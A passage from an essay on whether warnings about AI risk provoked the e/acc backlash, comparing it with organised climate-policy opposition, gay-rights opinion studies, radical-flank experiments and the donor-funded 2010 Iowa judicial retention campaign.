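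But the three conditions are loose, so they are easy to find in hindsight wherever a countermovement exists. *To Act or Not to Act* points out that researchers have rarely tested theories of social movements on cases where no movement emerged. It examines 20 communities that had reason to mobilise because they faced controversial proposals for large energy projects. Movements emerged in only 10. A threat was evidently not enough by itself, but a researcher who had studied only those 10 could easily have concluded that it was.

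### American opposition to climate policy

Climate change is a useful comparison because opponents of climate action organised more than thirty years ago and researchers have since read many of their files. On 23 June 1988, the NASA scientist James Hansen told Congress "with 99% confidence" that a long-term warming trend was under way. The American Institute of Physics history *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2026) says that Hansen had suggested a hearing would have more effect in hot weather, and that the temperature reached a record high that day. Several respected scientists publicly rebuked him for going beyond the evidence. By September, 58 percent of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect, up from 38 percent in 1981, and members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills.

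Some of the opposition is older than his testimony and some is not.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1946 | The American Petroleum Institute begins a $2 million publicity campaign |
| 1962 | Chemical companies attack Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, a book about pesticides |
| 1983 | Reagan administration officials call a government report on warming "alarmist" |
| 1984 | Three physicists found the George C. Marshall Institute |
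| 1987 | Governments agree in Montreal to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone |
| June 1988 | Hansen testifies |
| 1989 | The Marshall Institute publishes its first climate report; manufacturers form the Global Climate Coalition |

The Marshall Institute, which became one of the best-known opponents of climate science, was founded in 1984, before Hansen raised the alarm, but it began its climate campaign afterwards. According to InfluenceWatch, a reference site on advocacy groups, its founders created it to defend the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Brulle and Aronczyk date the serious effort to discredit climate science to the institute's 1989 report. The founding date therefore doesn't show that the opposition arose independently of Hansen. E/acc differs because its founders were writing about AI from the first day.

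The Global Climate Coalition, a group of companies and trade associations, looks much more like a response. The National Association of Manufacturers started it in June 1989 with 16 member organisations and first announced it publicly on 23 June, exactly a year after Hansen spoke. The coalition listed 43 members when it testified to Congress in July and peaked at 79 in June 1991. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, cites earlier research for the claim that industry created the coalition in response to what it considered a "very alarmist presentation" by Hansen.

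Brulle's second reason is that the Montreal agreement had just forced mandatory cuts on the petrochemical industry, and the coalition's members wanted to prevent similar cuts for carbon. The Intercept (2022) also reports that industries that emitted greenhouse gases feared they would be next. Hansen's testimony, the Montreal agreement and the 32 bills all came within about a year of one another, so we cannot tell from the coalition's founding which of them mattered most.

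The coalition's spending rose from around $550,000 in 1994 to more than $2 million in 1997, when governments negotiated binding limits on emissions in the Kyoto Protocol. By 2001, when President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty, spending had fallen back to around $550,000, even though the scientific warnings had become stronger. One coalition official recalled that many American firms decided after Kyoto that the Senate would never ratify the treaty, and "turned their attention elsewhere". Spending apparently depended on the threat of binding rules rather than the amount of alarm. But the coalition's accounts begin only in 1994, too late to show the immediate effect of Hansen's testimony, and other coalitions went on fighting climate policy after this one closed.

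Without Hansen, an industry coalition would probably still have formed. Exxon's managers did not learn about global warming from him. In *Potential Enhanced Greenhouse Effects*, Duane Levine (1989) told the company's board that scientists had studied the subject intensively for over a decade before it "recently leaped to the front page". Governments had created an international panel on climate science in 1988, and formal treaty talks began in February 1991. Companies that sold coal and electricity would have wanted someone to represent them at those talks. Hansen's testimony may therefore have brought this part of the opposition forward by a couple of years, as in the second row of the invented table. That is a guess, because his testimony may also have helped bring about the talks.

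Caution did not protect climate scientists from attack before 1988. Most of them stayed out of politics and trusted official reports to persuade governments. When the Environmental Protection Agency produced such a report in 1983, Reagan's officials called it alarmist, as industry later called Hansen. Brulle and Aronczyk trace the climate opposition partly to older groups with other grievances, including think tanks that opposed nearly all business regulation and western ranchers and miners who resented federal control of land. These groups would have disliked a carbon limit even if scientists had asked for one calmly.

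This older hostility to regulation is the closest parallel to e/acc. Like accelerationists, some opponents of climate policy went beyond denying the danger and welcomed what others feared. In the early 1980s the scientist Sherwood Idso argued that rising carbon dioxide would fertilise crops and was "something to be encouraged and not suppressed". At the 1992 Rio summit the Global Climate Coalition handed out a video with a similar message, *The Greening of Planet Earth*.

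Some people join a backlash for reasons other than money. *Experiences of modernity in the greenhouse*, a study of the Marshall Institute's three physicists, suggests that they joined the environmental backlash to defend their understanding of science and modernity, and their standing as an elite. Guillaume Verdon, also a physicist, wanted an ideology in which engineers are heroes. But the three had run some of America's leading scientific institutions, while e/acc's founders were pseudonymous engineers who felt their managers ignored them.

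The parallel fails in other ways. E/acc came before the 2023 alarm, while the main organised campaigns against climate science began after Hansen testified. The heads of leading AI companies also joined in the 2023 alarm, whereas coal companies and electric utilities did not help raise the alarm about climate. The climate coalition eventually split, but BP, the first major company to leave, left only in 1996.

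Climate opponents were also disputing something measurable. In December 1995 the coalition's own scientists told it that virtually all the sceptics' scientific arguments were false. Forecasts of human extinction from AI can't be checked in the same way, so honest people can reject them more easily.

The Global Climate Coalition had dues, committees and lobbyists, so it resembles Leading the Future more than e/acc. The climate case supports the idea that alarm can make opponents who already have something to lose organise faster. It gives little reason to think that alarm creates movements like the e/acc of 2022.

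### Do warnings turn the public against a cause?

Backlash against a movement can mean that many ordinary people change their minds, or that a few committed opponents begin to spend money and organise. Either can happen without the other, so evidence about public opinion does not show whether opponents have organised, or vice versa.

The best-known tests for backlash in public opinion concern gay rights. For decades, lawyers and scholars had warned that court victories for gay people might enrage the public and set the cause back. *Opinion Backlash and Public Attitudes* (Bishin, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) defines backlash as a large, negative and enduring shift in opinion after an event that threatens the status quo. Their 2016 paper, *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, describes how they looked for such a shift.

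Researchers recruited 2,402 people online and randomly assigned each to read one of four invented news stories. In one, a court legalised same-sex marriage in Oregon, and in another, the state legislature did. The third was about a gay pride parade, and the fourth, for comparison, was about gun control. Participants then answered questions about their warmth towards gay people, their support for same-sex marriage, and how much the issue mattered to them. If advances in gay rights caused a backlash, readers of the first three stories should have given more hostile answers than readers of the gun control story. They did not, even among evangelical Christians and people who strongly favoured social hierarchy.

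An invented story about Oregon might be too weak to anger anyone, but the researchers also studied the response to a real event. They questioned a new sample in the days after the Supreme Court ruled for gay rights in two famous cases on the same day in June 2013. Opinions were almost exactly the same as before.

Other researchers have found that support for legal gay relationships fell in polls after two Supreme Court decisions, *Bowers v. Hardwick*, which upheld a law against them, and *Lawrence v. Texas*, which struck one down. Since support fell after a defeat as well as a victory, backlash against victories can't be the whole explanation. Bishin and colleagues' own samples came from an online job site and were not nationally representative, though they report that larger surveys support their conclusion.

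It is hard to know how far this applies to AI. Opinion on gay marriage held steady partly because people rarely change views they have already formed. In early 2023 many people had barely thought about advanced AI, so a warning could have moved them further in either direction. The polls of autumn 2026 give no sign that the public had turned against the people raising the alarm, since far more Americans thought AI was developing too fast than too slowly.

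### Do radicals harm their moderate allies?

A related worry is that the most extreme members of a movement discredit the rest. In the AI debate, this would mean that Eliezer Yudkowsky's TIME article hurt the credibility of people who had asked only for research or modest rules. Sociologists call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and they have long disagreed about whether it makes the moderates look reasonable or the whole movement look mad.

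In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested this with two online experiments involving 2,772 participants. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The second was always the same moderate group. The researchers varied the first group's agenda (what it wanted) separately from its tactics (what it did to get it).

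In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and heating over 15 years or to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its members either held peaceful marches or damaged companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars.

| First group | Effect on support for the first group | Effect on support for the moderate group |
|---|---|---|
| Radical tactics | Lower | Higher: 73.15, against 69.31 when tactics were peaceful |
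| Radical agenda | Lower | No significant change |

Radical tactics made the moderates look less extreme by contrast, and people then identified more with the moderates. The effect was small, about a seventh of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's answers vary). An earlier experiment on animal rights had a similar result. Support for the moderates averaged 5.25 when the radicals used tactics such as throwing blood and entrails at meat trucks, and 5.01 when they did not. Radical tactics did not reduce support for the movement's broader aims in either experiment.

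Yudkowsky's article mostly set out a radical agenda, a worldwide halt to large training runs. If the results carry over to AI, the article should have somewhat reduced support for him and barely changed support for the moderates. His line about airstrikes is harder to classify. He was describing how states might enforce a treaty, which is part of an agenda, but some critics read it as a call for violence, which is a tactic. On that reading, the article might have made the signers of the one-sentence statement seem measured by comparison.

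Simpson and colleagues give two reasons for caution. Their participants read about both groups within minutes of each other, which makes a contrast more likely than if weeks had passed. The moderates might also gain less support, or even lose it, if opponents persuaded the public that the two groups were one. Accelerationists and their allies have tried to persuade the public of this, as Marc Andreessen did in his June 2023 essay.

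The participants were also ordinary members of the public, so the experiments can't show whether an extreme proposal makes an investor give money to the other side. For e/acc's political allies, that money may matter more than the public's reaction.

### Opposition from a few rich donors

Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020), in *Elite Mobilization*, tried to explain why journalists kept reporting a backlash against gay rights that did not show up in surveys. They argued that much of this backlash was the work of leaders, donors and organisations that already opposed gay rights and used each new event to raise money and rally supporters. They chose a difficult case for their theory, because many people considered it a classic public revolt.

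In April 2009 Iowa's Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage, a decision only about 27 percent of the public agreed with. In November 2010 voters decided whether to keep three of the judges, and all three lost, with about 45 or 46 percent of the vote each. No Iowa Supreme Court judge had lost such a vote in the 48 years since the system began.

The researchers found six contributions totalling $990,851, with about 1 percent of the money coming from inside Iowa. In comparable contests elsewhere, almost 62 percent was local. A popular uprising should produce many small donations, mostly from Iowans, since the ruling applied only to Iowa. The campaign against the judges also began 16 months after the ruling, launched by a politician who had lost the Republican primary for governor. Organisers recruited pastors and ran advertisements telling voters to turn the ballot over, because the question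 about the judges was on the back.

The pattern of donations shows who paid for the campaign, but it doesn't prove that the campaign made indifferent voters angry. Most Iowans already disagreed with the ruling, so the donors may only have helped them act on that opinion.

Bishin and colleagues do not count this kind of campaign as backlash, because they reserve the word for changes among the mass public. Under the counterfactual definition, the campaign was still a damaging consequence of the ruling, even if public opinion did not shift. Nobody would have spent nearly a million dollars to remove the judges over same-sex marriage if the judges had not legalised it.

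A few rich donors supplied much of the money for the accelerationist side of American politics, so it resembles the Iowa campaign more than a mass revolt. But the size of their donations does not show what provoked them. Richard Ngo blamed AI safety for giving accelerationists an enemy, but Bishin and colleagues describe leaders as always looking for usable issues, which suggests that the donors might have found another enemy.

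Money also affects how long an opposition lasts. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compares 26 gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups in the United States. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the gun rights groups, which had steadier revenue, kept growing for longer and depended much less on such moments.

If the same is true of AI, public alarm could strengthen both sides at first and leave the richer one ahead once reporters lose interest. E/acc had no dues or regular income and soon faded, while Leading the Future still had money to spend after the 2026 election.
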